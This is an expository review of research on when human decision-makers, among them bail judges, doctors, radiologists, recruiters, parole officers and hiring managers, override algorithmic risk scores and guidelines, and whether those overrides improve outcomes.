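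Passing the test shows only that no algorithm limited to the same nine facts could capture everything the doctors used. An algorithm given more facts might. If blood thinners explain the doctors' success, for example, a hospital could add a question about them to the score.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the New York judges measured the net effect of everything people add to the record. The swapping test shows only whether what they add contains any information, and it can detect information even when they add more noise.

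### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

A hospital that knows its doctors have extra information still has to decide when to rely on them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same patients with bleeding into seven groups by predicted risk. The groups were chosen so that decision trees of up to three questions could do little more to separate serious cases from the rest within a group. Doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups. Adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in the 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could be due to chance.

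The researchers then simulated rules that admit everyone in some groups, send everyone home in others, and leave the remaining groups to the doctor. One rule left a single group in the middle of the risk range to doctors and automated 86 percent of decisions. It cut the share of less serious cases admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 percent, but it caught 97.4 percent of the serious cases, compared with 99.7 percent for the doctors and the minimum of 99 percent in the guidelines. The data can't settle whether avoiding those admissions justifies missing more serious cases, because that depends on how much weight each outcome is given.

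*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), applied the same idea to 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight deep-learning models, which came from a public competition and dated from around 2020, assessed the X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But for the 148 patients whom all eight models classified as having a collapsed lung, the radiologists' answers correlated more strongly with the truth than any model's.

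Even so, the radiologists did not make many fewer mistakes. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so answering yes every time was right for those patients. Two of the radiologists were right about 107 patients and the third about 97. One of them correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones. The radiologists had information that the models' answers lacked, and using it well would mean combining it with those answers instead of handing these patients over to a radiologist.

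The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they must have read the same image differently from the models rather than learned something from the patient. The comparison used the models' yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the same patients. The researchers treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which could favor humans if radiologists tend to share habits.

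### Recruiters and unfamiliar applicants

Recruiters who screen resumes have much less to go on than doctors. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants without meeting them. About 10 percent of those they chose to interview took a job at the company.

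The researchers trained two algorithms on the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then compared them with the recruiters on applicants from 2018 and 2019. Each algorithm picked as many people to interview as the recruiters did in the same month. The first was a fairly simple regression that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. It had a modest AUC of 0.64.

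The second algorithm also valued learning about unfamiliar kinds of applicants. If the company has interviewed very few theater graduates, its data say little about how they do, and rejecting them all means it will never find out. This algorithm therefore ranked applicants by

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B,

where B is larger for people whose recorded characteristics are unusual in the data so far. Of two applicants with the same predicted chance, it picks the one about whom the prediction is less certain. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated both algorithms with the results for the people they had picked. They could do this only for people whom the company had really interviewed, so the second algorithm learned more slowly than it would in use.

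Li and colleagues estimate that the company would have hired 32 percent of the first algorithm's picks and 27 percent of the second's, compared with 10 percent of the recruiters' picks. The second algorithm's figure is probably lower partly because it tried out unfamiliar applicants. In theory, doing so should improve its later predictions and picks, but 16 months was not long enough to show this. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the recruiters' picks, 4.2 percent of the first algorithm's and 24.3 percent of the second's.

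The two estimates rely on imputation, because the company never interviewed most of the algorithms' picks. Imputation is safer here than in bail because the recruiters saw little that the algorithms did not. They did not talk to applicants, and the company's software put each application into standard fields. One thing they did see was the name of an applicant's university, where the algorithms had only its rank. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about managers who have met the candidate.

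Li and colleagues also checked whether the recruiters had noticed anything useful that was missing from the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters roughly at random, and some recruiters passed many more people than others. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, although they should have if recruiters could spot strong applicants. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they were assigned a lenient recruiter, the company was more likely to hire those the algorithms scored highly.

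The researchers also built a model of the recruiters' choices and looked at interviewed applicants on whom it and the first algorithm disagreed. The company hired 17 to 20 percent of those the algorithm preferred and 5 to 8 percent of those the recruiter model preferred. This is weaker evidence about the recruiters themselves, because the model leaves out any insight they had beyond the recorded facts.

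All these results measure success by whether the company hired the person, which depends on its interviewers' opinions. An algorithm that predicts those opinions will also reproduce any prejudice in them. Recruiters might also have passed over applicants who were likely to be hired to look for people who would do outstanding work. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Among the few workers with ratings, the kind of applicant recruiters favored was, if anything, less likely to earn a top rating, while those the algorithms scored higher tended to get better ratings. This doesn't support the idea that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers, but the sample is too small, and too heavily filtered by the company's own choices, to rule it out.

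## Overrides by judges who are shown a risk score

The New York judges never saw the algorithm that outperformed them, and the gains came from simulations in which judges followed it. Judges who do see a score can correct its mistakes or override it when it is right. Angelova and colleagues measured which happened more often in the mid-Atlantic city where the homeless defendant's bail form was used. Their study, published in a journal in 2025, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

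The algorithm was the city's simple points table. Judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. They still paid attention to it, since release rates dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain.

Twenty-nine percent of the people judges released against advice missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14 percent of those released in line with it. The judges may have been willing to accept more risk, so this gap doesn't prove that the lenient overrides were mistakes. The researchers therefore used a same-rate comparison.

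In that comparison, judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 percent did better. A 2010s machine-learning model built from the same facts would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and 95 percent of judges did worse than that model.

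Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offenses a year and save $2.8 million. They also calculate that the city could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate. This would add about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. But the number of offenses would rise, because more people would be free to commit them.

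### How firm the estimates are

The study claims that nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had released defendants by lottery. A lottery's misconduct rate would equal the average risk of all defendants, which the researchers estimated by extrapolation at 14.7 percent. The rate among the people judges released was 15.9 percent.

That difference is only slightly larger than the 1 percentage point standard error of the 14.7 percent estimate. If both figures are exact, about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have offended if released, compared with 16 percent of those who went free. Yet the jailed defendants had about twice as many past arrests on average, so it seems more likely that the extrapolation was a little low than that judges tended to jail the lower-risk defendants.

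The result also moves a lot when the researchers change the method or the outcome.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Extrapolation along a curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time and shift of the hearing | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
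| Arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| Offenses weighted by their cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The comparison with the algorithm is much more reliable, because judges released 88 percent of the people the algorithm recommended for release, so most of the relevant outcomes are on record. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that the algorithm would only match the judges if the people they jailed against its advice were about twice as likely to offend as the people they released in line with it. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and tried both best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm stayed between 87 and 90 percent.

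The judges' priorities among kinds of misconduct don't explain the result either, because most judges did worse than the algorithm on every kind. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the comparison separately by defendants' race, age, education and charge, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse in each group. Leniency toward a group such as the young is therefore unlikely to explain the result on its own. Judges could still have been more lenient toward defendants with a trait the researchers could not separate in the data, such as having small children.

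The study estimates that 10 percent of the judges, or about six, outperform the algorithm, but most judges' individual results are too imprecise to identify which ones do. The estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

The evidence that judges differ in skill is better than the evidence about how many are good. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who looked 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

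### What separated the better judges

To compare stronger and weaker judges, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90 percent chance that she did worse than the algorithm. Everyone else went into the stronger group, which handled 7,909 of the cases. The stronger group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm but whose records were too uncertain to meet the 90 percent threshold.

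The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger judges lowered it by 1.5. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between the groups, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them, so lucky judges were more likely to be placed in the stronger group.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and released similar shares of people at each risk score. They also used the recorded facts in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole than someone else with the same score, although the points table already counted that status.

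The researchers then modeled each group's decisions using only the facts in the points table. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. Poor use of recorded facts accounted for 0.7 of the 3.5 points that the weaker judges lost, and departures from their usual pattern accounted for the other 2.8. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions.

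In New York, such departures did more harm than good. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that a minority of judges may know something useful even when departures do harm on average. But the evidence for this rests partly on ruling out other explanations. If researchers sort judges into two groups by results, and both groups use the record in the same way, the better group will beat its model and the worse group will not, whatever the reason for the difference.

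Angelova and colleagues looked for the reason in the other facts on the bail form. Among defendants with the same score and record, the table shows how much each fact changed the chance of release, in percentage points.

| Fact on the form that the algorithm ignores | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
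| Warning from the pretrial officer, such as a threat to others | −0.5 | +2.3 |

According to the researchers, the first two facts are weak predictors of who will offend and the last two are better ones, though they do not publish those results. If so, the weaker judges reacted too strongly to the less predictive facts. But adding all the facts the researchers had coded from the form to the model of the weaker judges explained only another 0.3 points of their shortfall, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of that shortfall, and most of the stronger judges' success, is still unexplained.

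Money bail may be part of the explanation. Weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely than stronger judges to set it for defendants with the same score, and they performed especially badly when they set it, perhaps because the form didn't include the defendant's finances. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

The stronger judges may also have been better at preventing misconduct. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she ranks defendants no better than the algorithm does. The same-rate comparison would then overstate her predictive skill. Her ability to prevent misconduct would still matter to a court deciding whether to keep its judges, but the city could combine that ability with automated release decisions.

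The clearest example of noise is how judges ruled after a shocking case. Some judges held a hearing for a defendant arrested for homicide or another very serious violent felony while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, and it returned to normal by the fourth shift. The additional people detained were mostly those the algorithm recommended for release.

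One such case gives little reason to think the next defendant is more dangerous, and a judge who had learned something from it would not forget it within a few shifts. Release rates fell only among the weaker judges, by 5.6 percentage points, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers also found almost no change in misconduct among the people released, but that estimate is too imprecise to show much.

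In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much each of 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to set money bail. Stronger and weaker judges gave similar answers about factors the algorithm uses, but stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race and gender. These answers fit the rest of the findings, but they come from few judges and reflect what those judges were willing to tell researchers.

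Experience, party, gender, race, having a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were in the stronger group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. But the researchers tested eight traits, and this one result only just passed the usual statistical test, so it gives courts little basis for identifying better judges by their backgrounds.

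### Elections and blame

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines whether public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm better. The data cover 55 bail judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in competitive partisan contests in 2017. Shortly before the vote, those 17 judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Soon after it, they returned to their earlier behavior.

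Pretrial misconduct barely changed. That is surprising if lenient overrides are mostly errors, because the judges were making fewer of them and jailing more people whom the algorithm rated dangerous. Perhaps the extra people they jailed would have committed little misconduct if released. The effect may also have been too small to detect with only 17 judges facing election. The judges' views about risk probably didn't change with the election cycle, so some of their overrides must depend on how much they fear criticism.

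Fear of criticism could also explain why Kentucky judges became more lenient in 2011, when the state began recommending no money bail for people with low or moderate scores. Judges had already been receiving the scores, so Albright (2025) could test the effect of the recommendation alone in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Albright found that when a recommendation was added to an existing risk score, lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for defendants with low or moderate scores, compared with high scorers, for whom judges received no new advice. If advice matters only because it helps judges predict, adding the recommendation should have changed nothing. An increase in lenient decisions would be expected if the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge.

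Some of that increase could have come from judges looking at the score for the first time, because the same law required them to consider it. To measure this, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate scores, where the risk label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had already been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. Albright adjusted for the other 20 percent to reach the estimate of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases, those near the boundary between moderate and high scores.

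A simpler check gave a similar result. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, even though the score gave judges no new information about them.

These results fit Albright's explanation that official advice reduces the blame on a judge, but they don't measure blame directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to follow a default. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the general case, in which a recommendation gives a decision-maker a reason to follow it even if it provides no new information.

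Kentucky's results therefore can't show whether judges' overrides are accurate, but they do make override rates harder to interpret. A judge who thinks a defendant is safe may still set money bail because nobody has given her permission to be lenient. Judges also differed in how closely they followed the new advice, and Albright found in an earlier version of the paper that these differences widened racial gaps.

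*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode their tool's advice to detain, perhaps because they had little independence. An agency could easily mistake such a low override rate for evidence that its algorithm was very good.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

Blame seems to matter in sentencing too. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied two points-based scores that Virginia added to its felony sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The one for sex offenders could change the recommended range only by raising its upper limit for people with high scores. Yet in a draft of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that after courts began using this score, the chance of incarceration after a rape conviction fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about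 24 percent shorter.

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who offends again than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score gave judges a justification if a lenient sentence went wrong. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. It supports Albright's account, because the score changed decisions even though it came with no advice to be lenient.

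The other score was for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. According to *Assessing Risk*, Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and needed to free up prison space for violent offenders, so it wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, usually to probation or a shorter jail term. A commission built a table that assigned points for facts such as age, employment and past convictions. Judges received a recommendation to divert anyone who scored below a cutoff.

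Judges followed the tool's recommendation to divert someone in only 44 percent of cases. They also overrode the tool by diverting 27 percent of the people without that recommendation, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*. The advice still had some effect. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

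Virginia judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, apparently treating the lack of a recommendation as advice to be harsh. Total incarceration stayed about the same, so the state did not get the savings it wanted. The researchers found no sign that reoffending fell, and in the 2019 draft new felony convictions rose by about 1 percentage point. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time, perhaps because they didn't find it useful.

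The results were disappointing partly because judges often diverted defendants under 23 despite the points their age added to their risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been in prison or jail at least five times as an adult.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail overall, but young people would have received harsher sentences. In the 2019 draft, using the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. The relative increase in their sentences would have been 53 percent instead of 12 percent.

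Stevenson and Doleac think these overrides reflect other goals as well as any errors. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong punishment. Judges may also have underestimated the risk, and sentencing records can't separate these explanations. But mercy is a reasonable explanation, because the judges had the scores and were following an old legal tradition.

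They also argue that bail researchers may have mistaken the same reluctance to jail young people for bad prediction. That reluctance could account for some of the errors in New York. It does not explain the mid-Atlantic results, because Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the algorithm separately for younger and older defendants, and a general preference for leniency toward the young can't make a judge bad at ranking young people against one another. Among defendants aged 25 or under, 84 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and among older defendants 90 percent did.

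The Virginia score also had limited potential to predict who would reoffend. Even a new model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. Such a score could still sort people into groups with different average risks, but a judge who ignored it for a particular defendant lost little information about whether that person would reoffend.

Almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence. Some apparent overrides by judges were therefore plea bargains that the judges approved.

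### What judges say about the score

*Risk and Resources* draws on 24 interviews to explain how Virginia judges used the nonviolent score. Their use of it depended partly on whether the local area had any alternative programs. A judge may agree that a defendant is low-risk and would do well in drug treatment, but choose jail because the county has no treatment program. Court records would show an override, even though the judge agreed with the prediction and was responding to a practical constraint that the tool leaves out.

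*Judging Risk* found that 46 percent of those who qualified for the nonviolent assessment in 2016 scored low enough to be recommended for an alternative sentence. If a state wants judges to follow more of these recommendations, paying for programs might work better than improving the score.

In interviews, judges may give respectable reasons for decisions they made out of habit or fear. Researchers who spend time in courtrooms can check some of these explanations. Albright cites ethnographies by Christin and by Pruss that describe a "decoupling" between how officials expect people to use algorithms and what those people do.

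### Parole officers

Parole supervision allows a different test because everyone is already out of prison, so researchers can see who gets arrested whatever the officer decides. Assamidanov and Powell (*Striking a Balance*, 2023) studied people paroled from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored them from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision, but officers could choose a different level.

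Assamidanov and Powell focused on 8,352 people whose risk scores were next to a cutoff. Officers gave 1,254 of them closer supervision than the algorithm recommended and 941 of them looser supervision. People given closer supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people whose officers followed the algorithm. Looser supervision made no detectable difference to arrests. The researchers conclude that officers' discretion prevented crime when they chose closer supervision and saved effort when they chose looser supervision.

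That is the most favorable result for overrides in criminal justice, but the study's design makes it weak evidence. The main estimates compare people who received overrides with people who did not, and although officers were assigned at random, as the researchers stress, they chose whom to override. The researchers argue that officers picked riskier people for closer supervision, which would make the true benefit even larger. Their data on this are mixed. People who received harsh overrides had more violent convictions, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, which could make a new arrest of any kind less likely.

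Even if the closer supervision did prevent arrests, the officers may not have predicted anything the algorithm missed. If extra supervision helps everyone equally, an officer who assigned it at random would get the same reduction. To show that officers have useful private information, a study would need to find that supervision helps the people they choose more than it would help others with the same score.

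More recent work gives a reason to doubt that supervision has such large effects. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) used court data from Cook County, Illinois, to study a reform that reduced the cost of supervising parolees, and found no evidence that crime among them increased. Illinois and Georgia may differ, but if less supervision did not increase crime in Illinois, a drop of 5 to 8 points from somewhat more supervision in Georgia is harder to believe.

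*Risk Assessment Overrides* examined federal officers who changed the risk level that a points-based tool had given to people under supervision, and found that the changes did not improve prediction. This is a more direct test of whether officers know something the tool misses, because it compares how well the original and revised risk levels matched what happened.

Officers' accounts suggest that much of what they notice could go into a score. In focus groups summarized on *Our Research*, a page from Georgia's Department of Community Supervision, officers named unemployment, drug use, missed requirements and risky friends as warning signs, and stable work or housing as good signs. The same page describes a June 2026 study that tracked officers' stress hormones across more than 2,000 meetings with the people they supervised. Officers whose stress patterns were disrupted were more likely to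 be strict and less likely to build a relationship. The study did not look at overrides, but an officer's stress on a given day could plausibly add noise to them.

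## Overrides of job tests by managers and of guidelines and alerts by clinicians

A manager with ten jobs to fill usually has to pass over a high scorer to hire a low scorer. A manager who overrides a job test therefore normally disagrees with its ranking of the applicants, unlike a judge who is merely cautious. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined whether managers who often overrode a test hired better workers than managers who seldom did.

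### A job test with three colors

The study covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not reveal the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardized tests and call center work. Each worker did essentially one task and worked alone. Turnover was the firms' main concern. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed.

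The test was an online questionnaire about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. Before 2015, a testing company built an algorithm from earlier workers' answers and their later performance. It rated each applicant green for high potential (48 percent of applicants), yellow for moderate (32 percent) or red for low (20 percent). Managers had this rating as well as the resume and interview. The firms encouraged them to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

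Firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for lasting differences between locations. An earlier abstract of the paper, which reports 131 locations, put the gain in completed tenure at about 15 percent. Hoffman and colleagues later estimated 14 percent for workers who had already left. Their main estimate is just over 25 percent because it also accounts for people still in the job, who tend to stay longer. Either way, the colors held useful information, and at least some managers used it.

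The researchers call an override an exception. They count one each time a manager hires a yellow while a green in the same pool goes unhired, or a red while a green or yellow does. A pool is everyone the same manager was considering for the same location in the same month. Some pools give a manager more chances to make exceptions than others, so they divide by the largest number possible:

exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) / largest possible number.

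For example, suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager passes over three greens for the yellow, which makes three exceptions. The most the manager could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow. The exception rate is 3/19, or about 16 percent. The average across nearly 3,700 actual applicant pools was 22 percent.

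### Why frequent exceptions are revealing

A manager might make many exceptions because she knows a lot or because she judges badly. Hoffman and colleagues separate the two with a simple model, in which a manager's payoff from hiring someone is

U = (1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a good impression unrelated to a. The weight k is zero for a manager who cares only about a and judges it without bias. Nobody sees a directly, but each manager gets some private information about it from the interview and resume.

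Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information or a larger k, but better information improves their hires and a larger k worsens them. If managers differ mainly in what they know, those who make the most exceptions should hire the workers who stay longest.

Managers who most often made exceptions to the job test's ratings had the workers who left soonest. Researchers followed 91,000 hires by 445 managers and compared managers at the same location whose applicants had a similar mix of color ratings on the test. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. A firm with managers at the 10th percentile of exceptions would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than one with managers at the 90th.

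The same pattern appeared across locations. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by roughly a quarter where managers made exceptions at an average rate, but by only about 9 percent where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

In these firms, a high number of overrides was a sign of worse hiring, unlike in the mid-Atlantic bail court, where the better and worse judges overrode about equally often.

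### Were the managers looking for something else?

The most obvious reason for a manager to accept a shorter stay is to get a faster worker. Six of the firms measured output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. One standard deviation more exceptions was associated with a drop of 0.11 units an hour, compared with an average output of 8.4. That drop could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.08 units. The output data cover only a quarter of hires and don't measure politeness to customers or mistakes.

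Another check partly avoids the problem of selective labels. Some applicants whom a manager passed over one month were hired in a later month, so their tenure is on record. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them from the same pool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences from reds were clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. The comparison may overstate the quality of passed-over applicants, since it includes only those a manager eventually hired, and those who were never hired could have been worse.

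The data also don't record job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow one, the records show an exception she didn't choose to make. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often, and the result held.

A larger problem is that the main result compares managers with one another, not with the test alone. Suppose that workers hired strictly by color would stay 100 days on average. Managers who make a few good exceptions might get 110 days, and managers who also make some bad ones might get 103. More exceptions would then go with shorter tenure, as in the study, yet banning exceptions would shorten tenure under every manager. The passed-over applicants are better evidence against this possibility, at least for reds.

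The result therefore supports a limit on exceptions more than a ban. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work by the economist Alex Frankel, who found conditions under which capping the number of exceptions is the firm's best policy. They also warn that the managers in their study had little chance to discover their mistakes, because they were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Managers who fill complex jobs and then work beside the new employee may know more.

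### Blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat

An employer can see how long each new worker stays, but medical records don't show how the same patient would have done both with and without a treatment. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) used randomized trials to estimate the outcome missing from the records.

The patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. About 5 percent of untreated patients have a stroke each year. Warfarin, a blood thinner, cuts that risk by about two thirds on average but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Doctors can estimate the stroke risk with CHADS2, a points table from 2001. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended a blood thinner for patients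 who scored 2 or more, and allowed aspirin for those who scored 0 or 1.

The researchers studied about 113,000 new patients of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that mention, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterwards, the share of low scorers they treated fell by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of high scorers rose by 1.6 points. But even doctors who had mentioned the score departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases, so ignorance of the guideline does not explain most of these departures.

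To find out whether the departures were wise, Abaluck and colleagues used patient records from eight trials that had assigned blood thinners at random. They applied a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies across kinds of patients. When they checked the estimates on trials they had left out, the real differences between patients were only about half as large as estimated, so they shrank the estimates to match. Warfarin's estimated benefit still varied, from a reduction in yearly stroke risk of about 3 percentage points for patients at the low end to 6 points for those at the high end.

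They then assigned each veteran the estimated benefit for someone with the same recorded characteristics. If every patient took the drug for a year, it would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 major bleeds per 10,000 patients. Doctors treated 49.8 percent of patients. The table compares their choices with rules that treat the same number of patients.

| Who gets the blood thinner | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
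|---|---|---|
| The patients doctors chose | 49.4% | 202 |
| Patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% | 230 |
| Patients with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% | 247 |

Doctors did about as well as if they had chosen patients at random. Strict use of the existing score would prevent 14 percent more strokes. The better-known figure of 22 percent is for the new rule in the last row, which no doctor in the study had. (A 2021 draft of the paper gave 18 and 24 percent.) Making every doctor aware of the score, but leaving them free to depart from it, would increase the number of strokes prevented per bleed by only about 1 percent.

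### What the doctors might have known

Like imputation in the bail studies, these simulations treat people with identical records as identical. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that if doctors had useful private information, the doctors' real results would be better than those in the table.

They looked for signs of it in two ways. First, they worked out which kinds of patients doctors tended to treat, and found that the drug had not worked better for such people in the trials than the causal forest predicted. Second, they added many facts that the trials lacked, including past falls, muscle weakness, alcohol abuse, earlier bleeding and signs that a patient might not take the pills. These explained very little about whom doctors treated.

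Both checks rely on recorded facts, so they largely miss what a doctor learned by talking to the patient. Among veterans with no earlier stroke, those who took the drug had slightly more strokes than untreated patients with similar records, although the drug prevents strokes. The researchers attribute this to doctors, who tended to treat people at higher risk. If so, doctors noticed some signs of risk that were missing from the data.

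The doctors would match the guideline if they knew enough to choose patients who benefited only 14 percent more than their records suggest. That is possible, but the evidence gives little support to most of their stated reasons for withholding treatment. They often avoided treating old and frail patients for fear of bleeding. When Abaluck and colleagues reallocated treatment only among patients with a similar risk of dying, the best rule still prevented 19 percent more strokes. The trials also showed no reliable differences between patients in how much bleeding the drug caused, though bleeds may have been too rare for such differences to show.

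Older research that the paper cites suggests the fear was exaggerated. In one survey, doctors' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. Another study found that doctors changed their prescribing after one of their own patients on the drug had a serious bleed, much as some bail judges became harsher after a shocking case.

The details of this evidence are dated. Newer blood thinners, which may carry a lower risk of bleeding, arrived only near the end of the study, and a longer score has since replaced CHADS2. In the simulations, the longer score did only about as well as CHADS2, partly because it gives too much weight to blood vessel disease.

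### When the patient is a doctor

Doctors also depart from guidelines when they or their families are ill, as we would expect if they depart from them because they know better. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used records for the whole population of Sweden from 2005 to 2016 to measure how often people followed 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. These guidelines are general rules, such as taking a statin after a heart attack, and not risk scores.

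Patients with no doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time. Doctors and their partners, parents and children followed them 50.6 percent of the time, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar differences. The gap was wider for doctors themselves. The overall gap was about the same for guidelines to take a drug and guidelines to avoid one, so easier access to medicines can't be the whole explanation.

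This undermines the idea that people ignore guidelines mainly because they don't understand them. It doesn't show that the doctors were right, because Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure whether patients who departed from guidelines ended up healthier. Doctors could be using knowledge of their own cases, or they could be as overconfident in their personal medical decisions as in their professional ones.

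The pattern of departures from guidelines gives the doctors some support. During pregnancy, the gap between doctors' families and other people was smaller for drugs that women should never take than for drugs they should take only when clearly necessary. People who know medicine seem more willing to ignore a guideline when the evidence behind it is weaker, as an informed person would be. But doctors' families also followed the best-supported guidelines less often than other people did, which is harder to defend.

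The gap was widest for antibiotics, where guidelines are meant to protect public health more than the individual patient. A doctor who gives her own child a broader antibiotic than the guideline advises may have judged the child's interests correctly but cared less about everyone else's. Better prediction would not change that choice, because it depends on how she weighs those interests.

### Alerts that clinicians click past

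Clinicians override drug-safety alerts far more often than most other advice. These alerts appear when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another one, trigger an allergy or be too strong for the patient's kidneys. Most come from fixed rules rather than a model of the patient's risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts.

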